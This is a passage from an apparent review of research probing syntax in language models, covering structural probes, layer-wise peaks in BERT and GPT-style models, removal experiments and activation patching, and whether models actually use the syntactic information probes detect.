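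Antverg and Belinkov (2021), in *On the Pitfalls of Analyzing Individual Neurons in Language Models*, object more generally to the usual practice of judging a neuron ranking by the accuracy of the probe that produced it, because this mixes the quality of the ranking with that of the probe. They paired each of two probes with rankings from other methods, using a multilingual BERT and labels such as tense, number and gender. In many cases, one probe did better with a random or even reversed ranking than the other did with its own best ranking.

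They also compared the probe-based rankings with a much simpler one, which orders neurons by how much their average value differs between labels. The simpler ranking gave somewhat lower probing accuracy, but its top neurons usually had more effect on the model's output. The researchers tested this by shifting the values of selected neurons towards those typical of another label. For Spanish gender at layer 2, shifting 50 neurons from the simpler ranking changed the predicted word's gender but not its dictionary form in 37% of cases, compared with 29% for 50 neurons from the linear probe's ranking.

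All these results come from models released between 2018 and 2020. The 2023 study added RoBERTa and multilingual models, but these date from the same period and also use the words on both sides. The neuron rankings therefore provide no direct evidence about supertags in GPT or in the much larger left-to-right models now in use.

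## Dependency trees, constituents and larger models

Besides supertags, researchers have looked for whole dependency trees and phrases in the layers of BERT and similar models. Most of the models in the previous sections date from 2018 to 2020, but a few researchers have examined much larger left-to-right models. In masked language models, trees and phrases are clearest at about the same depth as supertags. There is less evidence on left-to-right models, and the studies measure different things.

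### Trees as distances

A dependency tree links each word to the word it depends on. In "Anna reads letters", both "Anna" and "letters" depend on "reads". The tree distance between two words is the number of links on the path between them. "Anna" and "letters" are two links apart, and each is one link from "reads". The distances between all pairs of words are enough to reconstruct the tree, apart from the direction of the links, because linked words are exactly those at distance 1.

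Hewitt and Manning (2019), in *A Structural Probe for Finding Syntax in Word Representations*, tested whether token vectors encode these distances. The vectors also carry a great deal besides syntax, so the plain distance between them may have little to do with the tree. The structural probe therefore learns a matrix B that keeps and rescales the useful directions, and then computes

d_B(hᵢ, hⱼ)² = (B(hᵢ − hⱼ))ᵀ (B(hᵢ − hⱼ))

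which is the squared distance between two words' vectors after multiplication by B. Training looks for the B that minimises

Σ (1/|s|²) Σᵢⱼ | d_T(wᵢ, wⱼ) − d_B(hᵢ, hⱼ)² |

where the outer sum runs over the training sentences, |s| is the number of words in a sentence and d_T is the tree distance. One B has to serve all sentences.

Suppose each token vector has three numbers and the third has nothing to do with syntax. A suitable B drops the third number.

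| Word | Token vector | After multiplication by B |
|---|---|---|
| Anna | (1, 0, 5) | (1, 0) |
| reads | (0, 0, −3) | (0, 0) |
| letters | (0, 1, 2) | (0, 1) |

Before the multiplication, the squared distances are 65 between "Anna" and "reads", 26 between "reads" and "letters", and 11 between "Anna" and "letters", so the subject and object seem to be the closest pair. Afterwards the squared distances are 1, 1 and 2, which are the tree distances.

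Hewitt and Manning used squared distances because they worked better in practice, and geometry may explain why. Plain distances cannot match a tree in which a verb has three dependents, because any two of them would have to lie on exactly opposite sides of the verb. Squared distances can match any tree, because each link can have its own direction at right angles to all the others.

To turn the predicted distances into a tree, the researchers connected all the words of a sentence by the set of links with the smallest total distance. For newspaper sentences from the Penn Treebank, they counted how many of the true links each tree contained.

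| Source of the tree | Correct links (%) |
|---|---|
| ELMo, layer 0 (no context) | 26.8 |
| Linking every word to the next one | 48.9 |
| Untrained recurrent layer on top of ELMo's layer 0 | 59.8 |
| ELMo, layer 1 | 77.0 |
| BERT-base, layer 7 | 79.8 |
| BERT-large, layer 15 | 82.5 |

On supertags, Zhang and Bowman's untrained network had scored slightly higher than their best left-to-right model, because the probe could learn a lot from neighbouring words alone. Here the untrained layer scores 17 points below ELMo's layer 1 and 20 below BERT-base, so the structural probe depends much more on what the model learned in training. The probe also needs only a small part of each vector, since accuracy stopped improving once B mapped the vectors to 64 or 128 numbers, out of 768 in BERT-base and 1,024 in BERT-large.

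A second version of the probe predicts how far each word is from the top of the tree, using the squared length of the word's vector after multiplication by another matrix. With vectors from layer 7 of BERT-base, it found the top word, usually the main verb, in 88.0% of sentences. With layer 16 of BERT-large, it did so in 90.1%.

Distance in the tree can differ sharply from distance in the sentence. *Finding Syntax with Structural Probes*, an informal account of the same work, uses the example "The chef who went to the store was out of food". "Store" is next to "was" in the sentence but four links away in the tree, while "chef" is only one link away. In a handful of similar sentences, with more and more plural nouns between subject and verb, the probe on layer 16 of BERT-large still placed the subject close to its verb. The probe's trees had mistakes elsewhere, such as attaching "the" to a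 verb.

### The best layers in BERT, and attention in GPT-2

Rogers, Kovaleva and Rumshisky (2020) surveyed more than 150 studies of BERT in *A Primer in BERTology* and reported that the structural probe was most successful at layers 6 to 9 of 12 in BERT-base and 14 to 19 of 24 in BERT-large. The supertag peaks that Liu and colleagues found, at layers 8 and 16, fall inside these ranges, as does the peak for dependency labels at layer 8. A supertag probe predicts one of hundreds of labels from a single word's vector, while the structural probe compares pairs of vectors and uses no labels. Because three such different measures agree, the middle-layer peak is unlikely to be specific to supertags.

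The survey also cites evidence that does not come from treebank labels. Goldberg found that BERT's performance on subject-verb agreement peaked at around layers 8 and 9. Lin and colleagues found that information about a word's position in the sentence declined from about layer 4 of BERT-base, while information about the sentence's hierarchical structure increased. Some studies located information about simple phrases in the lower layers, but Liu and colleagues located it in the middle layers.

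On left-to-right models the survey has much less to offer. A footnote observes that the BERT results are compatible with a study of the smallest GPT-2, Vig and Belinkov (2019), in *Analyzing the Structure of Attention in a Transformer Language Model*. That study trained no probe. It measured what share of the model's attention runs between words that have a dependency link:

Σ αᵢⱼ · dep(i, j) / Σ αᵢⱼ

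Here αᵢⱼ is the attention weight from token i to an earlier token j, and dep(i, j) is 1 if a dependency links the two words and 0 otherwise. Vig and Belinkov computed the share for every head over 10,000 Wikipedia sentences. They excluded attention to the first token, which received 57% of all attention, apparently because heads attend to it when nothing else is relevant. The share of attention along dependency links was highest in the middle layers.

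A high share does not always indicate syntax, though. The head with the highest share, 42%, is in the fifth layer and always attends to the previous word, whatever it is. Its share is high only because neighbouring words have a dependency link 42% of the time. The decline towards the top may also be due to distance, since the deepest layers attend to words further back, while linked words are on average only 3.9 tokens apart.

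The layer that fetches information need not be the one from which a classifier can extract it most accurately, as with the prompting-based probe of GPT-2. Still, the attention results fit the first GPT model's scores on pairs of words, which peaked at layers 8 and 9. Left-to-right models also seem to work out relations between words they have already seen mostly in the middle layers. Neither result explains why GPT's supertag curve is so flat.

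### The order in which parts of a tree appear

A single score per layer does not show which links of a tree the layer contains. *Derivational Probing* (2025) dates the appearance of different parts. For each layer, the researchers mixed the vectors of that layer and all the layers below it, as Tenney and colleagues had done, and trained a structural probe on the mixture. If S(ℓ) is the share of correct links with layers 0 to ℓ, and L is the top layer, then the expected layer is

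Σ ℓ · (S(ℓ) − S(ℓ−1)) / (S(L) − S(0))

The expected layer is the average layer number, weighted by how much each layer adds to the score. If a three-layer model scored 50% at layer 0 and then 70%, 80% and 80%, the expected layer would be (1·20 + 2·10) / 30, or 1.3. Because the mixture always includes the lower layers, the probe can still use information that later layers lose. The measure therefore indicates when a link becomes available, while a separate probe on each layer shows where it is clearest.

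The researchers distinguished the links between the main verb and its direct dependents from the links inside those dependents. The links in "The concert caused a major stir" divide as follows.

| Part of the tree | Links |
|---|---|
| Main structure | caused–concert, caused–stir |
| Inside the subject | the–concert |
| Inside the object | a–stir, major–stir |

The study used 50,000 automatically parsed, single-clause Wikipedia sentences and repeated the training with five random seeds. In both BERT-base and BERT-large, the main structure of the sentence had the highest expected layer in all four sentence types tested. BERT therefore seems to build trees from the bottom up, with small phrases before the main structure.

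Link length could produce the same order. Links inside a phrase usually join neighbouring words, while a verb may be several words away from its subject. The experiment does not compare long and short links of the same kind. In "Anna reads letters", both links of the main structure join neighbouring words. If such links also appeared late in BERT, the case for bottom-up construction would be much stronger.

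The main experiments cover only BERT because its tree can take shape only from layer to layer, with the whole sentence available from layer 1. In a left-to-right model, the tree also grows from word to word. At "caused", the model can only guess at "stir", so the link between the two words can't appear in any layer until the model reaches "stir". A method that follows only layers misses this part of the process, a limitation relevant to every comparison in this area.

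An appendix nevertheless applies the method to two sizes of GPT-2. In these models, the expected layers of the main structure and the smaller phrases are close together, which the researchers call parallel construction.

The result is the most direct sign so far that the two kinds of model differ in the order in which they process syntax, and not only in how much syntax a probe can recover. It does not show that the training objective causes the difference. In GPT-2, the vector of "the" is the same whichever noun follows, and the vector of "concert" cannot reflect the later verb it depends on. The probe has to place both words without that information, which could obscure the order in which links appear. Running the method on a left-to-right model before and after converting it to two-sided attention would show whether the order changes once later words are available.

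*Derivational Probing* also connects the timing of the main structure with verb agreement errors on sentences such as "The senators behind the brilliant architect avoid spicy dishes". The main structure appeared earlier than usual in the sentences that BERT-base got wrong, and later than usual in those that BERT-large got wrong. The researchers infer that there is a best time to put the sentence together. But BERT-base made only 16 errors in 1,000 sentences and BERT-large 17, so the inference rests on very few cases.

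### Phrases in four models

Dependency trees leave out much of a sentence's phrase structure. Arps, Samih and colleagues (2022), in *Probing for Constituency Structure in Neural Language Models*, compared the two kinds of tree for the Penn Treebank and found that only 54% of the word groups in the phrase trees also form a unit in the dependency trees. They probed BERT, RoBERTa, XLNet and the six-layer DistilBERT for phrases. All four models use context on both sides of a word.

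In one task, a linear probe received the vectors of two words and predicted the type of the smallest phrase containing both. In "Anna reads the letters", the answer is a noun phrase for "the" and "letters", a verb phrase for "reads" and "letters", and the sentence for "Anna" and "letters". When the probe could use all layers, accuracy was similar across the four models, ranging from 83.0% to 84.4%. The method of combining the two vectors mattered far more than the choice of model. Averaging the vectors instead of concatenating them lowered RoBERTa's accuracy from 84.4% to 63.9%.

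Probes on single layers did best in the middle of the network, and scores fell in the last layers of every model. The best layers in BERT were 6 to 8, consistent with the results for supertags and dependency trees, but in RoBERTa they were 4 and 5.

That difference matters for whether the training objective affects where syntax sits, because RoBERTa has the same architecture as BERT and also learns by restoring masked words. According to Rogers and colleagues, its developers trained it on more text, for longer and in larger batches, and dropped the second task of judging whether two stretches of text belong together. Such changes can evidently move the peak by two or three layers. XLNet's peak for supertags and dependency labels is also two or three layers below BERT's, so that gap is weak evidence that predicting words in a shuffled order, rather than something else about XLNet's training,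 moves syntax to lower layers.

Arps and colleagues also checked whether their probes relied on meaning, since a probe could identify "the" and "letters" as a noun phrase from what the words usually mean together. They replaced a third or two thirds of the words with others that occur in the same grammatical surroundings. This turns "chairman of Elsevier" into "chairman plus Elsevier" and produces sentences that are mostly nonsense. They then used linear probes to reconstruct complete phrase trees from the vectors of neighbouring words, and scored the trees by F1, the measure of matching phrases that Zhao and colleagues used.

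| Model | Original text (F1) | Two thirds of words replaced (F1) |
|---|---|---|
| RoBERTa | 82.6 | 72.8 |
| XLNet | 80.5 | 69.9 |
| BERT | 80.4 | 69.6 |
| DistilBERT | 79.9 | 69.7 |
| BERT with random weights above layer 0 | 51.4 | 44.7 |

Every trained model loses about ten points on the nonsense text, but the random network also loses nearly seven. RoBERTa's lead over the random network shrinks only from 31 points to 28, and BERT's from 29 to 25. So most of what training adds is information about structure that does not depend on a plausible meaning. Some of the loss may come from ungrammatical sentences, which the replacements sometimes produced, rather than from the lack of plausible meaning.

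The reconstructed trees differ more between models than their scores suggest. Two sets of trees from separate training runs on RoBERTa matched each other with an F1 of 96.3, but RoBERTa's trees matched XLNet's with only 81.8. Arps and colleagues conclude that models with different training data and objectives generalise differently about syntax. Their figures are not evidence that the objective in particular causes the difference, because RoBERTa and BERT share an objective and their trees match hardly any better, at 82.8.

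### Syntax and meaning in large left-to-right models

The largest model in the studies described so far has a few billion weights. In *Differential syntactic and semantic encoding in LLMs*, Acevedo, Laio and Baroni (2026) examined DeepSeek-V3, a left-to-right model with 671 billion weights, and repeated the main experiments on Qwen2-7b and Gemma3-12b. They asked at which layers sentences with the same structure, or with the same meaning, have similar vectors.

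They collected about 2,000 English sentences of six to ten words and paired each with a "syntax twin", an unrelated sentence with the same sequence of parts of speech. The twin of "The weary traveler stopped at an inn" is "A clever fox hid behind a bush". For meaning, they paired the sentences with paraphrases that had a different structure.

To compare the two sides of such pairs, the researchers looked at each sentence's nearest neighbour. Suppose that, at some layer, the traveller sentence is closest to a sentence about a sailor. If the layer encodes structure, the fox sentence should then be close to the sailor sentence's twin. The researchers ranked all the twins by their distance from the fox sentence, noted the rank of the sailor's twin, and did the same in the opposite direction. With N sentences and average ranks r₁ and r₂, the similarity is

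1 − (r₁ + r₂) / N

If the two sides have nothing in common, the average rank is about N/2 and the similarity is 0. If the neighbours always correspond, the similarity is almost 1.

When the researchers concatenated the vectors of the last six tokens, similarity between syntax twins was above 0.7 at every layer of DeepSeek-V3. When they averaged the vectors, which removes information about word order, similarity was lower but still above 0.4 at every layer. Similarity between paraphrases was low in the early layers, high in the central ones, and clearly lower again only at the last layer. Results for Qwen2-7b were much the same. In Gemma3-12b, paraphrase similarity peaked earlier and then dipped.

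Acevedo and colleagues also averaged the vectors of sentences with the same sequence of parts of speech to get a direction for that structure, then removed it from each sentence's vector. This lowered a linear probe's accuracy at identifying the sequence, measured at its best layer, from 85% to 10%. Removing a direction for the sentence's meaning, which they obtained by averaging the vectors of its translations into six languages, left the probe's accuracy at 85%. However, a search for the sentence's paraphrase then had the right one in its top three results only 66% of the time, down from 85%. The model therefore represents structure and meaning at least partly separately.

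The flat profile for syntax seems to conflict with the middle-layer peak in BERT, probably mostly because syntax is defined differently. A model can largely determine a sequence of parts of speech from the words, without working out how they combine. Li and Subramani likewise found that a word's inflection could be read from every layer of every model they tested. Acevedo and colleagues acknowledge that the same sequence of parts of speech can have two structures. In their examples, "with a spoon" modifies the verb in a sentence about eating a mango, while "in the plot" modifies the noun in a sentence about liking the twist. Supertags distinguish these cases, unlike the twins, though the researchers found few such ambiguities in their sentences.

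The study therefore shows that simple structural information stays accessible throughout a very large left-to-right model, and that meaning is most prominent in the middle layers. It does not show which layers determine what a phrase modifies or whether a verb has an object. It also includes no masked model, so it cannot show whether either pattern depends on the training objective. Replacing the twins with pairs that share a supertag sequence would be a small change and would make the experiment comparable with the work on BERT.

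### How firm the consensus on middle layers is

Graichen and colleagues systematically reviewed 337 studies, selected from 636 articles, which yielded over 3,000 individual results. Of the 56 probing studies that report a best location for syntax, most report the middle layers, but they generally describe syntax as stronger there, not as absent elsewhere.

"Middle" has no fixed meaning in this literature. BERT-base's supertag peak, at layer 8 of 12, is in the middle third of the network but also in its upper half. RoBERTa's best layers for phrases are 4 and 5, the last layer of the lower third and the first of the middle third. Because each paper sets its own boundaries, "middle" can cover anything from layer 4 to layer 9 of a twelve-layer model. Two studies that both report the middle can therefore differ by several layers, enough to hide the differences between BERT, RoBERTa and XLNet.

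The count also favours models with a clear peak, because a study can name a best location only if its curve has one. GPT's curve for supertags, for example, is nearly level. The reviewers judged the outcomes of 147 studies that used probes, but only 56 named a location. Many of the others probably never compared layers, but some may have found no clear peak.

Of the 147 studies, 85% reported that their probes recovered syntactic information. The reviewers warn that this figure may be partly due to publication bias, since positive findings are published more often than negative ones. The bias is less of a concern for the claim that syntactic information peaks in the middle layers, because a peak near the top would be as publishable as one in the middle. But researchers who expect a middle peak may be less inclined to question a curve that has one.

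The narrow range of models is the greater limitation. Of the studies in the review, 59% cover only models that use context on both sides, 28% cover only left-to-right models, and 13% compare the two. BERT and its variants account for 58% of the results. Many of the 56 studies may therefore have measured the same few networks, often on the same treebank, so their agreement is weaker evidence than 56 independent findings would be. New models have not corrected this imbalance, partly because probing has become less popular. The number of probing studies on models with two-sided context fell from 27 in 2022 to 11 in 2023, after an influential critique of the method.

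English dominates the literature just as strongly. It is the only language in 69% of the studies, and 91% include it. English marks most grammatical relations by word order, so a model has to combine information from several words to tell a subject from an object. In a language with case endings, some of that information is already in the word at layer 0, and a probe might find it lower in the network. Durrani and colleagues found the top neurons for dependency labels at similar depths in English, German and French, but the three are closely related, and only German marks case on most noun phrases.

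## Whether models use the syntax that probes find

A probe can succeed by reading information that the model does not use. Ravichander and colleagues showed in 2020 that models can encode linguistic properties that their task does not require. Layer profiles therefore show where syntax can be read, but researchers need other experiments to test whether the model uses it. Some compare probe scores with how the model handles grammar. Others alter the token vectors and see how the predictions change.

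### Probe scores and grammaticality tests

In *Mechanisms vs. Outcomes*, Agarwal, Jian and colleagues (2025) made the comparison for 32 open models with up to 8 billion weights. Twenty-one are left-to-right models, seven use context on both sides (versions of RoBERTa, DeBERTa and ELECTRA), and four are versions of T5, which has an encoder and a decoder.

They trained three probes on each model: the structural probe, a variant with a more constrained matrix, and a probe that identifies each word's head. Before training, they subtracted each word's layer 0 vector to reduce the influence of word meaning. For the main comparison, they used the layer that did best on the Penn Treebank, which was in the first half of the network for most models.

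The grammar test was BLiMP, a collection of 67 sets of 1,000 English sentence pairs. One sentence in each pair is grammatical and the other is not, as in "The letters near the door are old" and "The letters near the door is old". A model passes if it gives the grammatical sentence the higher probability. For left-to-right models, the researchers added up the log probabilities of the words, each given the words before it. For the others, they used a substitute that hides each word in turn and adds up its log probability given all the rest. (ELECTRA's discriminator is not trained to predict words at all, so its scores are hard to interpret.)

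They then fitted a straight line through the 32 models:

BLiMP accuracy = β₀ + β₁ · probe score

| Probe | Slope β₁ | p-value | Adjusted R² |
|---|---|---|---|
| Structural | 0.133 | 0.117 | 0.049 |
| Constrained variant | 0.127 | 0.157 | 0.035 |
| Head word | 0.000 | 0.998 | −0.033 |

A slope of 0.133 means that ten more points on the probe go with 1.3 more points on BLiMP. The line accounts for an estimated 5% of the differences between models at best, as measured by adjusted R². When Agarwal and colleagues analysed BLiMP's 13 grammatical phenomena separately, only the agreement of words like "herself" with their antecedents was significantly linked to a syntax probe. For subject-verb agreement, the slope for the structural probe was slightly negative. The researchers also trained a control probe on a task unrelated to syntax, reproducing the distances between GloVe vectors. This probe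 significantly predicted the models' accuracy on irregular word forms, so a single significant result is weak evidence.

Comparisons within each model gave similar results. For four difficult sets of pairs, the researchers checked whether the structural probe had found the one link that matters, such as the link between subject and verb. In three of the four sets, whether the probe found the link matched whether the model chose the right sentence only 40% to 60% of the time in most models. If a probe finds the link in half the sentences, the two outcomes would agree 50% of the time even if they were unrelated. In 41 of the 67 sets, no model had significantly higher probe scores on the sentences it judged correctly.

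The comparison across models is weaker evidence than the comparison within them. With 32 models, a correlation has to exceed about 0.35 to be significant, and the structural probe's correlation is 0.28. The comparison could have missed a modest relationship, particularly as many of the models are closely related. It is also possible that all the models use syntactic structure and differ on BLiMP for other reasons, such as how well they have learned rare words.

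*Linear representations of grammaticality in neural language models* (2026) compares a probe trained on grammaticality with sentence probabilities on minimal pairs. The probe was up to 13.4 points worse in small models, but the gap shrank as models grew, and in some models the probe was up to 6.9 points better. Large models can therefore contain information about grammaticality that their sentence probabilities do not fully reflect.

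### Surface cues that sway the probes

Some of the mismatch may come from the probes themselves. In *Probing Syntax in Large Language Models*, Diego-Simón, Chemla and colleagues (2025) tested the structural probe and the polar probe, which extends the structural probe by using angles between vectors to represent the direction and type of each link. They trained both probes on English web text, using layer 16 of BERT-large and of two left-to-right models, Mistral-7B and Llama-2-7B.

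In natural sentences, accuracy fell when the two linked words were further apart and when the link was deeper in the tree. At a depth of ten, the structural probe did no better than the plain distances between the model's vectors. Word predictability, measured by surprisal, made almost no difference. Surprisal is −log P(word | preceding words), which is high for unexpected words.

Distance and depth tend to rise together in natural text, so the researchers also generated 80,000 sentences that vary them separately.

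| Example | What varies | Result for the subject-verb link |
|---|---|---|
| The mouse quickly and silently moves | Adverbs before the verb | About 40 points less accurate at a distance of three words |
| The mouse by the cat moves | Another noun next to the verb | Mostly wrong, often because the verb is linked to both nouns |
| The mouse that the cat chases moves | Depth rises as distance falls | More accurate for the inner verb |
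| The cat believes that the mouse moves | Depth, at constant distance | Less accurate with depth, with some recovery in the last clause |

The second example was harder when the nouns were both singular or both plural, and when the verb had the wrong ending. People also make more agreement errors after an intervening noun, but they rarely misread a sentence this simple. Hewitt and Manning's probe had kept subject and verb close together in a few sentences with intervening nouns, but the larger test shows that such success is not typical. Diego-Simón and colleagues attribute the somewhat milder failure in BERT-large to its two-sided attention.

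They suggest three causes. Most links in the training text join neighbouring words, so the probe may learn to favour short links. A linear probe may also distort structure that the model stores nonlinearly, or the model itself may represent the structure imperfectly.

These errors matter for interpreting the BLiMP results, because an intervening noun also makes agreement pairs difficult. If the probe links "are" to "door" while the model correctly prefers "are" to "is", the two results disagree even if the model has used the right structure. The errors also matter for interpreting layer profiles, because a rise in the structural probe's score from one layer to the next may mainly reflect short links. A breakdown by distance would show whether long links peak at the same layer.

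### How much of a layer syntax accounts for

An ordinary probe predicts a label from a vector. Shen, Bentum and colleagues (2026), in *Beyond Decodability*, reversed the direction and predicted the vector from a list of known properties. Their encoding probe is a linear regression, scored by the share of variation it fails to reproduce:

unexplained variance = (sum of squared errors) / (total variation of the vectors)

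The researchers fit the regression once with all the properties and again without the syntactic ones. For example, if unexplained variance rose from 40% to 45%, syntax would account for five percentage points of variance that the other properties do not explain. The syntactic properties were part of speech, dependency label, the word's depth in the tree, the depth of the whole tree, the word's position and the sentence's length. A fastText vector represented the word itself. Such vectors already predict 63% of part-of-speech tags, so the regression needs this control.

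In BERT-base, leaving out either group of properties increased the unexplained variance at every layer, and leaving out the word vectors always increased it more. RoBERTa and ModernBERT, a more recent masked model, gave similar results. Syntax therefore affects these models' vectors beyond what word identity explains.

The ranking of words above syntax is less certain, since it depends partly on how many numbers represent each. In a speech model, cutting the word vectors from 100 numbers to 25 reduced their contribution to about 57% of its original size. The syntactic group also includes position and sentence length, and BERT adds position to its vectors at layer 0, so some of the contribution credited to syntax may come from word order. Leaving out only part of speech, dependency label and the two depths would give a better estimate of syntax's contribution.

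The method also shows that a probe may need only a small part of the information in a vector. In a speech model fine-tuned to recognise speakers, a classifier could still identify speech sounds from the top layers, although the sounds accounted for almost none of the variation there. But a small share of the variation can strongly affect a prediction, and Shen and colleagues note that their method cannot establish what a model uses.

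### Removing a property from the vectors

A more direct test is to remove the information and see whether the model gets worse. Elazar, Ravfogel and colleagues (2020), in *Amnesic Probing*, did this with BERT-base. They trained a linear classifier for a property such as part of speech and then deleted the direction it relied on. For a direction w of length 1, the new vector is

h′ = h − (w · h) w

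If h is (3, 4) and w is (1, 0), then h′ is (0, 4), and the classifier can no longer predict the property from it. Another classifier may still predict the property using a different direction, so the procedure repeats until no linear classifier does noticeably better than always guessing the most common label. BERT's output layer then predicts the words from the altered vectors.

Any damage to a vector can hurt predictions, so Elazar and colleagues also removed the same number of random directions for comparison. They then gave the correct labels back to the model and retrained its output layer to see whether its accuracy recovered.

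With unmasked input, BERT reproduced 94.1% of words. Removing information about 12 broad parts of speech from its representations lowered this to 61.9%, while removing random directions lowered it only to 89.7%. Removing information about phrase boundaries caused no such drop. A probe could identify the beginning of a phrase with 85% accuracy, yet removing that information slightly improved word prediction. Across the six properties tested, probe accuracy had almost no correlation with how much removing a property reduced word prediction accuracy.

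Removing part-of-speech information also hurt BERT's predictions of hidden words more for some kinds of word than others. Accuracy fell from 82% to 17% on determiners such as "the", but only from 47% to 35% on verbs. BERT often predicted a content word where a function word belonged, such as "rotate" for "and".

The largest effects in the study are the least reliable, because Elazar and colleagues had to delete 738 directions from vectors of 768 numbers to remove dependency labels, which left little information of any kind. *Improving Causal Interventions in Amnesic Probing with Mean Projection or LEACE* (Dobrzeniecka, Fokkens and Sommerauer, 2025) repeats the test with two methods that change the vectors less. Mean projection deletes one direction per label, the difference between the average vector of words with that label and the average of all other words. LEACE provably removes all linear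 information about the label. The table gives word-prediction accuracy in per cent, with the result for random directions in brackets.

| Removal method | Dependency labels | 45 fine parts of speech | 12 broad parts of speech |
|---|---|---|---|
| Repeated deletion, Elazar and colleagues | 7.1 (12.3) | 12.3 (56.5) | 61.9 (89.7) |
| Repeated deletion, new run | 8.7 (4.7) | 14.6 (4.9) | 73.0 (90.2) |
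| Mean projection | 79.5 (94.0) | 65.4 (93.9) | 86.9 (94.1) |
| LEACE | 86.8 (93.7) | 71.0 (94.0) | 90.2 (94.0) |

In the rerun of the original method, random deletion did more harm than targeted deletion for two of the three properties, so the method could not show that BERT used them. The gentler methods can show this because random deletion does almost no harm under them. Using them to remove dependency labels causes a drop of 7 to 15 points, compared with 87 in the original study. BERT's output layer uses this information, but far less than the first results suggested.

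### Removal at each layer of BERT

Elazar and colleagues also removed properties from one layer at a time and ran the layers above on the altered vectors. The results depended heavily on whether the word was visible.

| Property | Most damaging layer, word hidden | Most damaging layer, word visible |
|---|---|---|
| Broad part of speech | around 3, and 12 | 11 |
| Beginning of a phrase | 5 and 7 | not stated |
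| End of a phrase | 6 | not stated |

For hidden words, probes recovered part of speech accurately only towards the top of the network, yet much of the harm from removing it occurred around layer 3. For visible words, probes recovered it with over 80% accuracy at every layer, but removing it was most harmful at layer 11, where performance fell by 41 points. The layer where a probe works best is therefore a poor indicator of where the information matters most. Nearly all layer profiles of BERT come from visible words, although its training relies mainly on hidden ones.

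Later layers can rebuild a property that was removed from an earlier one, so the layer where removal does the most damage is not necessarily the layer that uses the property most. When the researchers removed part of speech from one of the first seven layers of visible words, probes on later layers recovered it to within 6 to 13 points of the usual accuracy. After removal in the upper half, accuracy was 17 to 46 points below usual. Late removal may do more harm partly because fewer layers are left to repair it. For hidden words, later layers recovered little of what was removed early. After removal at layer 2, probe accuracy on later layers stayed between 33% and 42%, compared with 32% from always guessing the most common tag.

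These layer results come from the original removal method, and the number of deleted directions varied between tests. The contrast between hidden and visible words is large enough to take seriously, but using LEACE could change the exact layers.

### Three measurements on the same sentences

*Encoded but Not Decoded* (Lu, Wang and Huang, 2026) gives left-to-right models a different test, using sentences in which a verb has an unstated subject. In "John told Mary to leave", Mary is the one who is to leave (object control). In "John promised Mary to leave", it is John (subject control). Choosing the nearest noun therefore gives the right answer after "told" but the wrong one after "promised".

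The researchers wrote 48 items, 16 each in English, Chinese and German. They tested the model's answers with a direct question and a choice of paraphrases. They also applied the model's own output layer to the vectors of each layer to check which of the two names scored higher, and trained linear probes to choose between the names. The table gives accuracy in per cent, using the best layer for the last two measures.

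| Model | Answers | Output layer | Probe |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-0.6B | 59.4 | 70.8 | 93.8 |
| Qwen3-0.6B, instruction-tuned | 51.0 | 66.7 | 83.3 |
| Qwen3-14B, instruction-tuned | 79.2 | 79.2 | 100.0 |
| Llama-3.2-1B | 57.3 | 68.8 | 81.2 |
| Llama-3.2-1B, instruction-tuned | 51.0 | 58.3 | 62.5 |
| Gemma-4 E4B | 56.2 | 60.4 | 60.4 |
| Gemma-4 E4B, instruction-tuned | 46.9 | 58.3 | 66.7 |

In every model, the probe did at least as well as the output layer, and the output layer did at least as well as the model's answers. The order also held in each language when Lu and colleagues combined the models' results. The widest gap between the probe and the answers was on subject-control questions in the small instruction-tuned Qwen3 (instruction tuning is further training that teaches a model to follow requests), where 25% of the answers were correct and the probe scored 90%.

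This order is partly due to the scoring. The probe and the output layer are each scored at their best layer, while the answers are scored as the average of two tests. With 48 items, guessing can score anywhere from about 36% to 64%, so the best of many layers will usually look better than chance.

The probes of the smaller models also seem to have learned individual verbs rather than the control relation. When Lu and colleagues tested the probes on verbs absent from their training, only the probe of the 14-billion-weight Qwen3 kept its high accuracy on subject control. The gap between that probe's accuracy and the model's own answers depends on how the model is tested. The model chose the right paraphrase for 58% of subject-control items, but it scored 94% and 96% in two versions of the test when the researchers averaged over both orders of the answer options. A different scoring method gave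 50%. Since the one model whose probe clearly detects the relation also answers almost perfectly in some formats, it is unlikely that the model generally fails to use the relation.

### Activation patching

To see which layers affect the answer, Lu and colleagues used activation patching, which copies vectors from one run of a model into another. Suppose the model gets a "promised" sentence wrong. The researchers run it on a second sentence of the same type and language, called the donor, and save the vectors of the two names and the final verb at, say, layer 20. They then rerun the first sentence, replace the corresponding vectors with the saved ones, and run the remaining layers. If the answer becomes correct, something in those vectors influences it. Because any replacement disrupts the model, they subtracted the success rate with donors the model gets wrong from the rate with donors it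 gets right.

| Model | Probe's best layer | Best layer for patching | Gain on subject-control questions |
|---|---|---|---|
| Llama-3.2-1B | 7 | 9 | 0.24 |
| Qwen3-0.6B | 18 | 18 to 20 | 0.21 |
| Qwen3-0.6B, instruction-tuned | 16 | 26 | 0.37 |
| Qwen3-14B, instruction-tuned | 17 | 27 | 0.19 |

In the two models without instruction tuning, patching worked best at or near the probe's best layer. In the two instruction-tuned models, patching worked best ten layers above the probe's best layer. Lu and colleagues conclude that instruction tuning changes the layer at which the answer becomes available to the output layer, leaving a range of layers where a probe can find the information but the output layer cannot use it.

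That would be an important result for layer profiles, but the evidence is preliminary. Only the small Qwen3 model has a before-and-after comparison. Patching started at the probe's best layer and moved upwards, so it could not have found a shift downwards. In the larger model, gains were similar from layer 22 to 27, so "ten layers" is imprecise. Correct donors at layer 27 of that model also made object-control answers much worse (−0.42). If the layer simply held the answer in usable form, they should have improved those answers too.

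Lu and colleagues also pushed the vectors of the small instruction-tuned model along the direction that the probe uses. Even strong pushes changed no answer in the intended way. Xun (2026), in *Lagged Coupling*, found the same on a larger scale with tasks that do not test syntax. In six sizes of Pythia, a family of left-to-right models, a probe could read the target almost perfectly from early in training, but pushing along its direction had no detectable effect in 43 of 48 combinations of model size and training stage. The best direction for reading a property need not be one that affects the later layers.

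### Unused in one test, or unused

Defenders of probing can reply that a property with no effect in one test may still matter at another layer or for other words. When Elazar and colleagues removed information about phrase boundaries from BERT's top layer, it made no difference to word prediction. Removing it at layers 5 to 7 did make BERT worse at predicting hidden words, so the model may already have used the information by the top layer. Likewise, a researcher who tested part of speech only on verbs would have missed most of its effect.

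Models may use the trees that probes find for something BLiMP does not test, so BLiMP alone is weak evidence that they ignore those trees. BLiMP compares whole sentences, often differing in one word, and a model may be able to judge many pairs from a local cue. The same argument is much less convincing as a general defence of probing, because one can always imagine another use that nobody has tested. It becomes useful when someone specifies in advance which layer and kind of prediction are involved, as with phrase boundaries. Removal experiments also cannot prove that a property is unused, since they delete only what a linear classifier can find.

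### Tests on both kinds of model

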